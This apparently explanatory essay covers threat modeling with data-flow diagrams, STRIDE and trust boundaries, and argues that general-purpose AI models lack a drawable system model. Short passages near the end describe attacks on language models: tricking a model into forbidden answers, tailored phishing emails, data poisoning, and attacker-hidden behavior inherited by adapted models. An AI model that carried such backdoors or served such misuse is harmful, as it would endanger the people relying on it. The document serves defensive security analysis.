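# Data-flow diagrams, trust boundaries and the missing system model for general-purpose AI

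## System models in software security and the general-purpose model

Threat modeling is a structured review of a design, usually a software design. Reviewers ask what could go wrong and what to do about it, ideally while the design is still easy to change. To do this, they need a description of what they are reviewing, called a system model. In software, the system model is usually a diagram with shapes for the parts, arrows for the data that moves between them, and dotted lines where trust changes.

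General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, will be built into other companies' products, most of which do not exist when the models are assessed. Assessors cannot yet diagram those products, so they have had to find other starting points for judging what could go wrong.

### Four questions, one of which calls for a drawing

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by a group of practitioners, defines the activity as "analyzing representations of a system". *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) likewise defines it as finding and analyzing threats "in the context of a specific system". Both definitions assume that a system exists and that somebody has described it.

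Most current practice follows four questions, which Adam Shostack, who once ran the threat modeling process at Microsoft, worked out between 2006 and 2014. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, gives them in this form:

1. What are we working on? The answer describes the thing under review, often with a simple picture.
2. What can go wrong? Here the team looks for threats.
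3. What are we going to do about it? A team may reduce a risk, remove it, accept it or pass it to somebody else.
4. Did we do a good job? Shostack has in mind both whether the work was effective and whether it was efficient.

He prefers "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?" because the second question would lead a team to analyze the whole product, including finished parts that are hard to change. "Working on" limits the review to what the team can still alter. "We" limits it further, because the team that writes a mobile app and the team that runs its servers should each look first at their own half. A good answer to the question therefore makes clear what is in scope and what is not.

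The questions are not limited to software. Shostack says they work just as well for crossing a busy street, so anyone can ask them about an AI model, but the first question is already hard to answer.

In software, data-flow diagrams answer this question so often that people call them threat model diagrams. Shostack considers that description true but incomplete. The diagrams are older than threat modeling, and teams also use other drawings, such as state machines (which show the conditions a program can be in and the events that move it between them) or charts of the messages programs exchange. A team doesn't specifically need a data-flow diagram, but it would struggle without some answer to the question.

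Yskout and colleagues looked at 20 projects that Toreon, a Belgian threat modeling company, carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. In every project, the participants first made a model of the system, typically a whiteboard draft of a data-flow diagram, and only then held a session to find threats. In one project, the experts spent 15 of their 45 hours building and cleaning up the model and 16 finding and analyzing threats. The projects all come from one consultancy, and a Toreon employee co-wrote the paper, so the sample documents a common habit but doesn't prove that the order is necessary. The habit is consistent with what developers at Microsoft had concluded earlier. *Threat Modeling, once again*, a Microsoft blog post from 2007, recalls early sessions where people sat in a room and wondered what an attacker might do. Its author thought this was much better than nothing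 but depended too much on a rare way of thinking, and he came to believe that a team without a good diagram probably has no good threat model either.

### The parts of a data-flow diagram

A small web shop illustrates the notation. Shoppers browse and order through a web page, the shop's program handles the orders, a database stores them, and an outside company charges the cards. *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (Shostack, 2008) describes four kinds of element, to which Microsoft added the trust boundary.

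| Element | What it stands for | In the web shop |
|---|---|---|
| External entity | A person or system outside the team's control | The shopper with a browser; the payment company |
| Process | Code that receives data and does something with it | The shop's program |
| Data store | Data at rest | The database of products and orders |
| Data flow | Data on its way from one element to another | Orders in and pages out; charge requests out and confirmations in; database queries and their results |
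| Trust boundary | A line where data or commands pass between parties with different privileges or trust | Between shopper and program; between program and payment company |

The drawing has ten elements: four shapes and six arrows. Shostack reports that a typical diagram at Microsoft had between 10 and 150 elements, not counting the boundaries, so this one is at the bottom of that range. *Security Threat Modeling* (Sion, Yskout and colleagues, 2020) explains that when a drawing gets crowded, the team can draw the inside of one process in a separate diagram. The diagram for the shop's program might show a search page, a basket and a checkout, connected by arrows.

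The arrows show how data moves and leave out the order in which the code runs. According to the 2007 post, confusing the two is the most common beginner's mistake, because developers are used to thinking about code, while attacks come in through data.

The external entities in a data-flow diagram depend on who draws it. The shop's developers draw the payment company as a rectangle at the edge of the page and don't try to describe what happens inside it. The payment company's engineers would draw its internals in detail and make the shop a rectangle. Both diagrams are valid, and each records a team's decision about where its responsibility stops. The team has to make that decision before it can start drawing.

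Most of what matters for security happens at trust boundaries. Suppose the shop's web page sends an item's price back to the shop with the order. A shopper with a little skill can alter the message and buy a television for one euro. The developers may object that their page checks the price before sending it, but the program that talks to the server might not be their program. According to the 2007 post, this objection came up among the writer's own colleagues more often than he could count. The mistake is easy to find on the diagram because the price travels along an arrow that crosses a dotted line, from a party the shop doesn't control into code that acts on what it receives. The shop's program should instead look up the price in its own database.

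Practitioners use "trust boundary" in several competing senses, but the one in the table is enough to read a diagram. Once the diagram is drawn, the team asks a fixed set of threat questions about each element, depending on its type. This procedure is called STRIDE per element. The team doesn't ask these questions about anything missing from the diagram. Microsoft's training page *Data-flow diagram elements* warns that a team that leaves out parts of the system risks releasing it with vulnerabilities.

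### From telephone switches to security reviews

The notation began as a way to describe programs, with no thought of attackers. In DeMarco (2002), in *Structured Analysis*, the software consultant Tom DeMarco traces it back to Bell Telephone Laboratories in the 1960s, where some 600 people were building a computerized telephone switch. The written specifications were long narratives that he and the other programmers found almost impossible to work from. What they used instead was a giant diagram by Erna Hoover, who managed the simulation group, which showed the system as a network of parts with information moving between them. DeMarco drew similar networks on later projects, improved them after meeting SADT, a diagramming method from the firm SofTech, and began teaching the result in 1975 under the name "structured analysis". His book *Structured Analysis and System Specification* spread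 it through the industry. (DeMarco dates the book to 1975, but Sion and colleagues, like most later writers, cite it as a work of 1979.)

Microsoft's first documented threat modeling method, from 1999, had no diagram. In an internal paper, *The threats to our products*, Kohnfelder and Garg (1999) sorted threats into six categories whose initials spell STRIDE: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. For each category, they considered which kinds of Microsoft product it could affect. A list of threats can therefore come before a drawing, but Kohnfelder and Garg relied on their close knowledge of the products. For example, they ruled out elevation of privilege, which means gaining rights that one should not have, for Windows 95 and its siblings because those systems ran everything with full rights anyway. They could not have concluded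 this if they had known only that the product was software.

Data-flow diagrams joined the method within a couple of years, and in 2008 Shostack described seven or eight years of practice with them. By 2001, DeMarco had come to doubt the use of his notation for ordinary business software, where he thought the structure of the database often mattered more than the flows. Security reviewers had adopted it, according to Shostack, because the diagrams are easy to understand and a great many attacks involve data moving through the system.

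### A model without a system around it

Point 63 of the EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications", regardless of how it is placed on the market. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before release. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, introduced new definitions for small and mid-sized companies and for "safety component", but did not change point 63.

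Its last element matters most here. A model is general-purpose partly because other people build it into other things. The Act calls anyone who builds an AI model into an AI system a "downstream provider", whether the model is their own or somebody else's.

Callaghan Innovation's *General-purpose AI*, a New Zealand government fact sheet on the European rules, explains that a general-purpose AI system combines a model with other components such as hardware, software and a user interface. A language model alone is a very large set of numbers that turns input text into output text, and it has no users, database or permission to do anything.

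A deployment is a model together with the software, tools, data, permissions and users around it in one particular use. The software closest to the model is the harness. It assembles the text the model receives, carries out the actions the model requests (such as looking up an order or running a program), and stores the information the model needs from one step to the next. An AI agent, a program in which a model pursues a task over many such steps, is also a deployment. The European Commission's view is that an agent will typically contain at least one general-purpose model and count as an AI system, since it will usually have some form of interface.

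The web shop might use one model in two ways. In the first, the model answers shoppers' questions, and its harness lets it read the order database and issue refunds of up to fifty euros. In the second, the model helps the shop's programmers, and its harness lets it read and change the shop's source code. An engineer could diagram either system in an afternoon, but the two diagrams would have different external entities, data stores and trust boundaries. The likely accidents would also differ, from a wrongly paid refund to a security hole in the checkout code. The model is identical in both systems, and its maker may never learn about either.

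The Act's vocabulary divides along the same line. For AI systems, it defines "intended purpose", which covers the specific context and conditions of use, and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". "Systemic risk" is the large-scale danger that the most advanced models might pose. The Act defines it by capabilities rather than uses, as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Whether regulators and laboratories should assess models or systems is disputed, but anyone who starts from the model will need to discuss capabilities.

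A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. Suppose a shopper asks the assistant for a refund that the shop owes her. The model may well have the capability to talk her out of it by inventing a rule about opened packaging. Its propensity is how often it would do so across thousands of such conversations, which could be almost never. One clear success is enough to show a capability, although a failure may only mean that the tester asked badly. Measuring a propensity takes many trials, under conditions that resemble actual use. Neither a capability nor a propensity amounts to permission. If the harness has no refund function, the assistant cannot pay refunds, whatever the model can do or tends to do.

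Software companies have long faced a mild form of this problem. In 2008 Shostack noted that makers of widely sold software struggle to estimate who will attack it, since different deployments face different threats. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an article for developers, observes that threats frequently appear only when someone combines systems into a larger one, because this often breaks an assumption that one of the parts relied on. For example, a program may end up on the internet when its developers never meant it to be there. Even so, Microsoft's teams could diagram the product they were about to ship, and they treated everything outside it as external.

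Most of what a security engineer would want to include in a diagram of a general-purpose model lies outside the product. This includes the web shop's refund limit, order database and customers, and their equivalents at every other company that will use the model. Because these deployments are unknown when the model is assessed, assessors need a substitute for the diagram. It would have to give them something definite to question, as the diagram of the web shop does, and a way to notice what they had left out.

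## How a data-flow diagram produces a list of threats

STRIDE per element matches the types of element in a data-flow diagram with the six STRIDE threats. Each threat is the failure of a property that a secure system should have, and each type of element tends to suffer only some of those failures. In *Uncover Security Design Flaws Using The STRIDE Approach*, a 2006 article for software developers, Hernan, Lambert and colleagues pair elements with threats as follows.

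| Threat | What happens | Property that fails | Elements to ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Somebody pretends to be another person or program | Authentication | Processes, external entities |
| Tampering | Somebody changes data or code without permission | Integrity | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Repudiation | Somebody does something and can plausibly deny it | Non-repudiation | Processes, external entities |
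| Information disclosure | Somebody reads what they should not | Confidentiality | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Denial of service | The system stops working for those who need it | Availability | Processes, data stores, data flows |
| Elevation of privilege | Somebody gains rights they should not have | Authorization | Processes |

According to Shostack, the pairings come from an unpublished analysis by Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard of known vulnerabilities, some from a public catalog and some from Microsoft's security response center. The table therefore reflects where threats had tended to appear, and Shostack doesn't claim that it holds everywhere. It covers the kinds of flaw that Microsoft issues updates for, and he suggests that another organization could extend it, for example by adding information disclosure by external entities to catch some privacy problems. Microsoft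 also made an exception for data stores that hold logs. The team asks about repudiation there too, because an attacker could delete the logs and then deny the actions recorded in them.

Microsoft wanted a table like this because most of its engineers were not security experts. Its earlier advice to "think like an attacker" had meant nothing to many of them. Shostack would challenge security experts to think like a professional chef, to show them how the engineers felt.

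### The Fabrikam sales database

Hernan and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on an invented company, Fabrikam, which wants to collect accounting files from its sales force, analyze them on a central server and produce weekly reports. Some threats are already obvious, because confidential files have to be sent to the server and the server has to identify who belongs to the sales force. A team could reasonably start planning defenses at this point if the system is low-risk or the team knows similar systems well. For a riskier system, Hernan and colleagues warn that a list of threats made this way would contain only what the team's members know and happen to remember that day.

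The team's first diagram of the system has two processes on the server side, one that collects the files and one that analyzes them. It also has two data stores, a list of the salespeople's computers and a database for the results. One data flow carries the sales data to the collection process, another carries the list to the same process, and a third carries the results from the analysis process to the database. A trust boundary separates the server from the clients, which are the salespeople's computers. On the client side, the diagram shows a salesperson, an accounting program, the accounting data and a sending process for each client.

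One rule of thumb for finding faults in such a drawing is that data can't appear from nowhere or vanish, so every data store needs a writer and a reader. Fabrikam's diagram breaks this rule because the results go into the database and nobody reads them. The customer never mentioned a reader, but a security review needs to include one, even if a designer might call it out of scope, because anyone who can read the database can also leak it.

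Data also can't move by itself, so some process must read and write it. Faily, Scandariato and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualisation of Data Flow Diagrams for security analysis*, turned this rule into a formal condition that software can check. Every arrow must connect a process to another process, an external entity or a data store. If the web shop's developers drew an arrow straight from the shopper to the order database, they would leave out the program in between, along with all six questions about it.

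The remaining rules concern how much detail to show. A team can merge similar elements that sit inside the same trust boundary, and it should be wary of modeling both sides of a boundary at once. Fabrikam's second diagram therefore shows collection and analysis as one process, although the programmers may still build them as two programs. It also shows the clients as external entities, without their inner workings.

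Hernan and colleagues consider this last change powerful. As with the web shop's page, the program that contacts the server may not be the one the designers wrote, so a careful drawing of it might describe something that isn't there. The laptops need their own diagram, in which the server is an external entity.

### From the drawing to the threats

The team now goes through the elements one by one and asks the questions the table lists for each. Hernan and colleagues use the three flows from the first diagram.

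The sales data travels over the internet from laptops with varying levels of security, so somebody could change it or read it on the way. Somebody could also make the collection server unreachable, which would do the most damage on the last day of a quarter.

The list of sales computers leads to more discoveries. An attacker who adds a computer to it can submit false sales, and one who removes a computer can stop a salesperson from registering any. The second attack might count as tampering or as denial of service. Hernan and colleagues call it tampering and advise against worrying about the label, since the categories are only there to prompt ideas. Competitors might also want to see the list, as might employees who suspect that layoffs are coming. While examining the list, the team may notice that nobody has decided how salespeople will prove who they are. This is a spoofing threat, which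 the table doesn't assign to data flows, but the team should write it down anyway. The same threat will come up again when the team considers the sales force as an external entity.

The third flow, from the analysis process to the database, is entirely on the server's side of the trust boundary. The same three questions apply, but the answers depend on whether the boundary is in the right place.

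When a team asks about the data stores, it often finds that the design is unfinished. For example, the team can't tell who would want to tamper with the results database until somebody specifies what it holds. It might contain salespeople's bonuses or customers' credit card numbers, which attract different attackers, including employees with legitimate access.

All six questions apply to the collection process. An impostor posing as the process could gather everything the sales force submits. A salesperson might overwrite earlier figures and deny it. An attacker who can read the process's memory may not need to break into the database, and one who can make the process run their own code can do nearly anything else on the list.

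Even so, this round of questions misses an easy attack. Microsoft kept a second set of checklists, called threat trees, which break each pairing of threat and element into more specific questions. For tampering with a data flow, the first question is whether the flow has a defense against replay, in which somebody sends a valid message a second time. Fabrikam's has none, so a salesperson competing for a trip to Hawaii could submit the same sales twice. The team had already asked about tampering with this flow but had thought only of altered data. STRIDE per element helps a team look in the right place, but what the team finds still depends on what its members know about how such elements fail.

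### Counting the questions

Since the number of questions depends only on the type of each element, a team can calculate it in advance. For a diagram with P processes, S data stores, F data flows and E external entities, the number of questions is

6P + 3S + 3F + 2E

The server side of Fabrikam's first diagram has two processes, two stores and three flows, which gives 12 + 6 + 9 = 27 questions. The web shop has one process, one store, six flows and two external entities, so its developers have 6 + 3 + 18 + 4 = 31 questions to answer, more than half of them about the flows.

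These totals depend on how the diagram is drawn as well as on the system. When Fabrikam's designers merge their two processes, they remove six questions, although the finished software may be exactly the same. Each external entity they add creates two questions, and each arrow creates three. The number of questions also differs from the number of threats, because one question may lead to no threats and another to several, as the question about tampering with the sales data did.

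The formula measures the amount of work. A diagram with 150 elements, the top of the range that Shostack gives for Microsoft, would produce 465 questions if it had the same proportions as the web shop's. Such long lists are tedious, but a team can divide them up. Hernan and colleagues suggest, for instance, that networking specialists could study information disclosure on the network flows.

A variant called STRIDE per interaction applies the questions to each exchange between two elements, rather than to each element separately. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) compares the two procedures with 45 students and reports no significant difference in precision (the share of reported threats that were correct) or productivity. A 2018 experiment also found no difference on these two measures, but it did find one in recall, the share of the real threats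 that people found. The choice of variant may therefore affect how many threats a team misses.

### Trust boundaries set the priorities

A team should not spend the same effort on all 27 questions. Hernan and colleagues compare the flow of sales data, which crosses the trust boundary from the internet, with the flow of results inside the boundary. They conclude that the sales data flow deserves more of the team's time because it is more exposed, but that the inner flow still deserves some. They see merit in both the theoretical view that the inner flow needs no attention, because the team trusts everything inside the boundary, and the practical view that anything can fail.

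Microsoft had also tried scoring threats to rank them, using a scheme called DREAD. Shostack thinks DREAD may suit some systems, but he objects that it produced numbers without defining their scales, which made judgments look like calculations. Trust boundaries give a rougher ranking that a team can explain by pointing to the diagram. They also determine much of the diagram's size, because designers add detail wherever they need to show what happens to data as it crosses a boundary.

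This ranking is reliable only if the line is in the right place. Fabrikam's first diagram suggests that the analysis process and the results database run on the same machine. If the database is on another machine, the results travel over a network, and the flow that seemed safe may be about as exposed as the one from the laptops. The diagram doesn't show whether the designer made a wrong assumption or nobody has decided yet where the database will run.

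### What the notation leaves out

The uncertain location of Fabrikam's database is part of a more general problem. Sion and colleagues argue that data-flow diagrams lack four kinds of information that a security review needs. Their example is a hospital whose system receives patient records from physicians and copies them to a cloud service.

Data-flow diagrams have no symbol for a defense, such as a login check or encryption, or for the designers' assumptions about attackers, so two people can look at the same hospital diagram and disagree about what is already protected.

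A data-flow diagram represents data only as a label on an arrow. A reader can't tell which data is sensitive, or whether the "health data" that goes from the physician to the hospital is the same "health data" that goes on to the cloud. The diagram also doesn't distinguish data that a program treats as data from data that it treats as code. Suppose a shopper types some text into the web shop's search box, and the program pastes it into a database command. If the text is itself a fragment of a command, the database will carry it out. Engineers call this attack SQL injection, after the language of the commands. The diagram shows one arrow from the shopper to the program and another from the program to the database, but it doesn't show that text from the first can become instructions on the second. Sion and colleagues note that SQL injection is old and still among the most common security problems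 on the web. They trace EFAIL, a more recent weakness in encrypted email, to the same confusion of data with code.

**Levels of abstraction.** Software relies on layers beneath it that the diagram doesn't show. TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages, keeps the hospital's records secret on their way to the cloud. A reviewer can't tell from the word "encrypted" on an arrow that this protection comes from a lower layer, or what would happen if that layer failed.

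The diagram doesn't show which machine each program runs on, although this affects who can reach the program and where the access checks belong. Fabrikam's designers ran into this problem.

When the drawing leaves this information out, a team at best writes it down as assumptions next to the diagram. At worst, only the people who were in the room know it, and they will forget parts of it and disagree about others. Sion and colleagues conclude that the quality of the result depends too much on having an expert present, and they call for a richer language made for threat modeling. They admit that no such language is readily available and that a richer one would be harder to learn. The simplicity they criticize in data-flow diagrams also lets many people take part in threat modeling.

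### Four meanings of a dotted line

The problem is worst for the trust boundary, for which Sion and colleagues find three meanings in use:

- The line separates different levels of trust or privilege.
- The line records an assumption about the attacker, such as which parts of the system an outsider cannot reach.
- The line shows deployment, such as which machines share a local network.

Their hospital diagram mixes all three. The boxes around the hospital and the cloud service show where things run, while a smaller box inside the cloud marks a different level of privilege. The cloud box might also mean that the attacker is outside it, but the hospital box may not. A designer who mistakes a line on a network map for one between levels of privilege could put an access check where it does no good and omit one where the system needs it.

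Shostack replied to *Security Threat Modeling: Are Data Flow Diagrams Enough?* in *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog. He recommends the paper but objects to the word "enough" in its title because it implies a single standard for every organization. He also adds a fourth meaning of "trust boundary", in which a boundary exists only where some control separates two principals (parties that can act in the system, such as users or programs).

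Under the first three meanings, a dotted line describes what the designers believe about who has which rights, where the attacker is, or what runs where. His addition, the fourth meaning, lets a reviewer ask what enforces the line, and an answer such as "nothing yet" is a finding. Fabrikam's first diagram had a clear line between the server and the sales force, but nobody had decided how salespeople would log in. By Shostack's definition, the designers still had to build that boundary.

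The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Shostack and Laurens Sion both co-wrote the paper by Faily and colleagues, which leaves the diagram as simple as it is and takes the missing context from other documents about the system's users and goals. They tried this on a hypothetical water company, based on a real one in Britain, where a technician updates the software that controls remote equipment such as pumps. In a separate description of the technician's work, he was short of time and the task was demanding. Their software combined this description with the diagram and flagged the arrow from the technician to the updating process as a likely source of human error, which the diagram alone would not have revealed. However, somebody has to write and maintain the other documents, and Faily and colleagues acknowledge that small teams may not have the resources.

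### Do the diagrams help?

Hernan and colleagues at Microsoft write that in nearly every case the procedure revealed a design problem that might otherwise have gone unnoticed until much later. But they were reporting on their own method and had nothing to compare it with. When a reviewer asked Shostack for evidence that Microsoft's approach was the right one, he replied that he claimed only that it was useful. Two later experiments tested the diagrams with control groups.

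Schneider, Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues (2024), in *How Dataflow Diagrams Impact Software Security Analysis*, gave 24 master's students six questions about the security and structure of an application. The students worked on two similar open-source applications in consecutive weeks. In one week they had the source code and a short written description, and in the other they also had a data-flow diagram. They scored 6.75 out of 9 on average with the diagram and 4.79 without it, a 41% improvement that would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.0025).

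The benefit was largest where the code was hard to read. For one question, the students had to identify which other parts of the application a certain component sends data to. With a diagram, they could follow the arrows instead of having to recognize three different programming techniques, and their average score doubled. The diagram barely helped them identify which component handles authorization, probably because that component was named "auth_server". The students took about the same time with the diagram (35 minutes) as without it (34 minutes), and they were no better with it at pointing to the lines of code that proved their answers.

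The diagrams in this experiment were also much richer than Fabrikam's. A program had generated them from the source code, with links to the relevant lines and notes about security features such as encryption. They supplied some of the information that Sion and colleagues find missing from ordinary diagrams, so the 41% may not apply to a sketch on a whiteboard.

Mbaka, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the usefulness of Data Flow Diagrams for validating security threats*, found no such benefit. They gave 98 students in two countries a list of threats, some real and some made up, and asked which were real. The students could consult a sequence diagram, which shows the messages between the parts of a system in order. Adding a data-flow diagram made no significant difference to their performance, although they considered it the more useful of the two. In *Security Threat Analysis and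 Risk Assessment* (2025), a set of conference slides, Mbaka makes the stronger claim that performance with and without the diagram was statistically equivalent.

These results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. Schneider and colleagues compared a diagram with no diagram, and their students had to find facts about an unfamiliar program. Mbaka and colleagues compared two diagrams with one, so their students all had a picture of how the parts communicate. Those students also only had to judge a list of threats that somebody else had produced.

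Judging a threat often requires knowledge that a plain data-flow diagram doesn't contain. *Usefulness of data flow diagrams and large language models* (Mbaka and Tuma, 2024) gives an example of a made-up threat from a related experiment, in which an attacker without any privileges can add code to a project on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The threat is false if the project's owner has turned on a setting that protects it, but a diagram would show an arrow to the project whether or not the setting was on. Mbaka's slides also describe an experiment in which four groups judged threats using a data-flow diagram, advice from a language model, both or neither. The groups with extra material did no better than the group without any.

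The experiments suggest that people understand a system better with a diagram of it, but that a second diagram adds little and that having a diagram isn't enough to determine which threats are real. This fits Hernan and colleagues' advice that another kind of diagram will do as long as readers still divide the system into parts and check each one. Neither experiment tested the procedure as Fabrikam's team would use it. The students received finished diagrams, so they never had to discover that nobody reads the database. In one experiment they answered questions about code, and in the other they judged a ready-made list of threats, so neither experiment shows whether drawing a system leads people to find more threats.

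That would be hard to measure, because nobody has a complete list of a new system's threats to check results against. In 2006, Hernan and colleagues wrote that there was no well-established way to measure the quality of a threat model. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (2026) notes that researchers have typically compared results with the judgment of human experts, and instead tries comparing them with the known flaws in applications deliberately built to contain them.

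### What the procedure takes for granted

STRIDE per element works only under conditions that software teams rarely need to mention, because an ordinary software project usually meets them.

The system must have a finite number of parts that somebody can list. Without values for P, S, F and E, the formula gives no total, and a team can't know what it has skipped. Hernan and colleagues tell designers to check that they have included every file and setting their program touches. Microsoft required individuals to sign off that the threat model included all the trust boundaries and accurately described what the team was building.

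The team must also know where the data goes. It can leave some details open for a while, as Fabrikam's designers did with the location of their database, but it must be able to settle them by asking a colleague or making a decision. The diagram may differ from the code programmers eventually write, and checking the code against the diagram is a separate task.

Somebody must be able to change the design. Microsoft's guidance ranks the responses to a threat in this order: redesign; standard defenses, such as access lists; new defenses, which call for caution; and accepting the risk. Fabrikam's designers can deal with the duplicate sales reports by giving every file a unique number, because they own the program that receives the files. They can't change the salespeople, who are external entities, so they can only decide what the server will accept from them.

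Finally, the list of questions gives the team a stopping point, because it ends once they have asked every question about every element. Fabrikam's designers have 27 questions to answer, and they won't have more unless somebody changes the diagram. Finishing the list doesn't prove that the system is secure, partly because new threats can appear when somebody connects it to another system. There is also no clear point at which the answers are good enough. Mbaka and Tuma observe that threat analysis lacks a "definition-of-done", so practitioners keep going back over their material to reassure themselves that they haven't overlooked anything important. Hernan and colleagues tell teams to repeat the process until they are comfortable with the threats that remain.

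## Why a general-purpose model cannot be drawn this way

Suppose a company asks a threat modeling team to review its new language model a month before release. Nobody has built anything on the model yet, so the team can draw only one process (the model), one external entity (anyone who might use it) and two data flows (a prompt going in and a response coming out). The formula used for Fabrikam gives 6 + 2 + 6 = 14 questions for this diagram.

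### What the fourteen questions miss

These questions identify threats that a company offering a model over the internet needs to defend against. Somebody could impersonate a user, or a user could deny having sent a prompt. An eavesdropper could read the prompts and responses, alter them on the way or cut the connection. A criminal could set up a fake copy of the service. Somebody could tamper with the model's weights, copy them, or overload the servers that run the model. The company might keep no record of what the model answered, and a user might get the model to do something the company has forbidden. The company can draw its own servers, logs and login system in a data-flow diagram, as it would for any other product.

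None of the questions is about what a user does with a response. *AI safety is not a model property*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks the recipient into opening a harmful link or file. In small tests, they found that language models could use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. Such an email might tell an employee that a project deadline is urgent and that she needs to open the attachment. The text is ordinary office mail, and the harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to.

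If the team checks this case against its list again, it finds nothing wrong. The user is who he claims to be, nobody read or altered the prompt, and the service was running. Elevation of privilege comes closest to fitting, since that label could cover a user who tricks the model into answering a forbidden request. But this user only asked for an email, so he didn't need a trick.

The team might try adding the employee to the diagram. The email goes from the user to her, and both are external entities, so an arrow between them would break the rule, formalized by Faily and colleagues, that every arrow needs a process on at least one end. If the team draws her anyway, the table gives them two questions to ask about her, whether somebody could impersonate her and whether she could deny something she did. Both questions are about trouble she might bring to the system, so they miss the harm the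 system causes her.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, attributes this mismatch to the different aims of security and safety engineering. Security engineers protect a system from outside threats, while safety engineers try to prevent it from harming its surroundings. Threat modeling belongs to security, so Khlaaf considers it poorly suited to finding harms an AI system might cause. She would still use it within a broader safety assessment, because an attacker who manipulates a model can make it harm other people.

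Shostack suggested that other organizations might extend the table, and a team could also add a question about what an authorized user could do with a process's output and to whom. For the web shop's program, the answer would be short, since its outputs are web pages, database queries and charge requests. The model's output is text on almost any subject, for readers the team can't name, and the team knows too little about the model's future uses to answer the question.

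### Unknown parts and unspecified functions

The web shop's developers can list everything their program connects to, but the model's maker can't, because its customers will choose the connections after release. Even 20 optional tools, such as a calendar, a mailbox and a payment service, would allow 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible combinations. A team that spent one minute on each would need about two years without a break.

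In one respect, the task is easier than this number implies. STRIDE per element examines elements one at a time, so the team could draw all 20 tools on one page. If each tool is an external entity with an arrow in each direction, it adds 2 + 6 = 8 questions. The whole diagram then has 14 + 160 = 174 questions, which a patient team could answer.

But some threats arise only from combinations. A tool that reads customer records and a tool that posts to a public website may each be harmless alone, but a model with both could publish the records. The procedure can't rule out such cases even in ordinary software. Hernan and colleagues admit that they couldn't show that components that each resist spoofing still resist it when combined. The figure of 20 tools is also only an assumption, because a customer's programmers can write a new tool in an afternoon and give it whatever data and permissions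 they like.

The model itself causes a different difficulty, because nobody has a list of its functions. When the web shop's developers draw their program as a circle, they know what it is supposed to do. It should charge the listed price, so a television sold for one euro is plainly a failure. A language model's engineers write the training program, but as Khlaaf points out, the model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. Many methods that give engineers confidence in ordinary software, such as mathematical proofs about the code, depend on working out a system's behavior from its design. Khlaaf wrote in 2023 that equivalents for machine learning either didn't exist or were still being developed.

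The maker can write rules for how the model should behave and train it to follow them. Khlaaf regards these rules, which AI researchers usually discuss as "alignment", as system requirements. In safety engineering, requirements are only a starting point, because a system can meet all of them and still do harm. For example, a model that writes a clear, polite email about an urgent deadline has met any reasonable requirement for writing emails, even if the email causes harm.

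The maker also has little control over what surrounds the model. It can retrain the model, refuse customers, and look for abuse on its own servers, but it can't lower the web shop's refund limit or require that an employee approve large refunds. If the maker publishes the model for anyone to download, it can no longer refuse customers or watch what they do.

Even so, the team would finish its 14 questions quickly, and the completed list might reassure people who hadn't noticed how little the diagram showed. When Fabrikam's designers finish their 27 questions, they have at least considered every part of the server they are building.

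### General-purpose software before language models

Software makers have dealt with unknown deployments for decades. Hernan and colleagues wrote about the problem in 2006, and Shostack did in 2008. The makers of an operating system can't list the programs that people will run on it. They faced far more than a million combinations long before anyone connected tools to a language model.

Developers deliberately write the functions of conventional software. A spreadsheet adds, sorts and draws charts. A database accepts commands in a defined language and checks each one against a list of permissions. The developers may not know who will use these functions or why, but they can document them, diagram the programs that carry them out, and recognize when a function goes wrong. When they fix a fault, the fix usually works for every customer.

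Developers of such products can also say what counts as valid input. Shostack describes the common security advice to accept only what is explicitly allowed. This advice assumes that an engineer knows what to expect, such as a correctly formed email message. Data that passes such a check is trustworthy only for certain purposes, which he found easy to define for small problems but hard in general. A language model is an extreme case because any text is a valid prompt, and almost any text could be the right response to some prompt.

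Shostack also hoped for better tools to compare threat models with code, so that a team could find connections missing from its diagram. The code that runs a language model would be of little help for this, because it is much the same whether the model has learned to write poems or to break into computers.

People also expect different things of the maker. Nobody thought that the threat model for a spreadsheet should cover a fraudster who uses it to keep his accounts. Narayanan and Kapoor take a similar view of AI, and compare trying to build a model that nobody can misuse to trying to build a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The comparison works well for phishing emails, which criminals could already write without AI. It works less well where a model supplies expertise that its user lacks, in chemistry for example, because a spreadsheet doesn't do that. Models differ in how much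 expertise they supply, and the maker can't tell how much from the design.

### Drawing how the model was made

If the surroundings are unknown, a team could draw the model's origins instead. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML), a small research group in Virginia led by the software security specialist Gary McGraw, has done this twice. In McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020), *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, the group drew a generic machine learning system with nine components and arrows for the information that flows between them:

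1. raw data in the world
2. dataset assembly
3. datasets
4. the learning algorithm
5. evaluation
6. inputs
7. the model
8. the inference algorithm, which runs the trained model
9. outputs

Four of these are processes and five are things or collections of things. If a team treated the five as data stores, STRIDE per element would produce 24 + 15 = 39 questions, not counting any for the arrows. McGraw and colleagues used their own method and found 78 risks. They then adapted the work to language models in BIML's *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Large Language Models* (2024), which describes 81 risks and ranks ten as the most important.

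The diagram works well for finding threats that enter during training. An attacker might plant false or malicious text on websites that the maker is likely to collect (data poisoning). Confidential text in the training data may become part of the model, and a user may later extract it. A company that adapts somebody else's model for a narrower task may inherit behavior that an attacker hid in the original.

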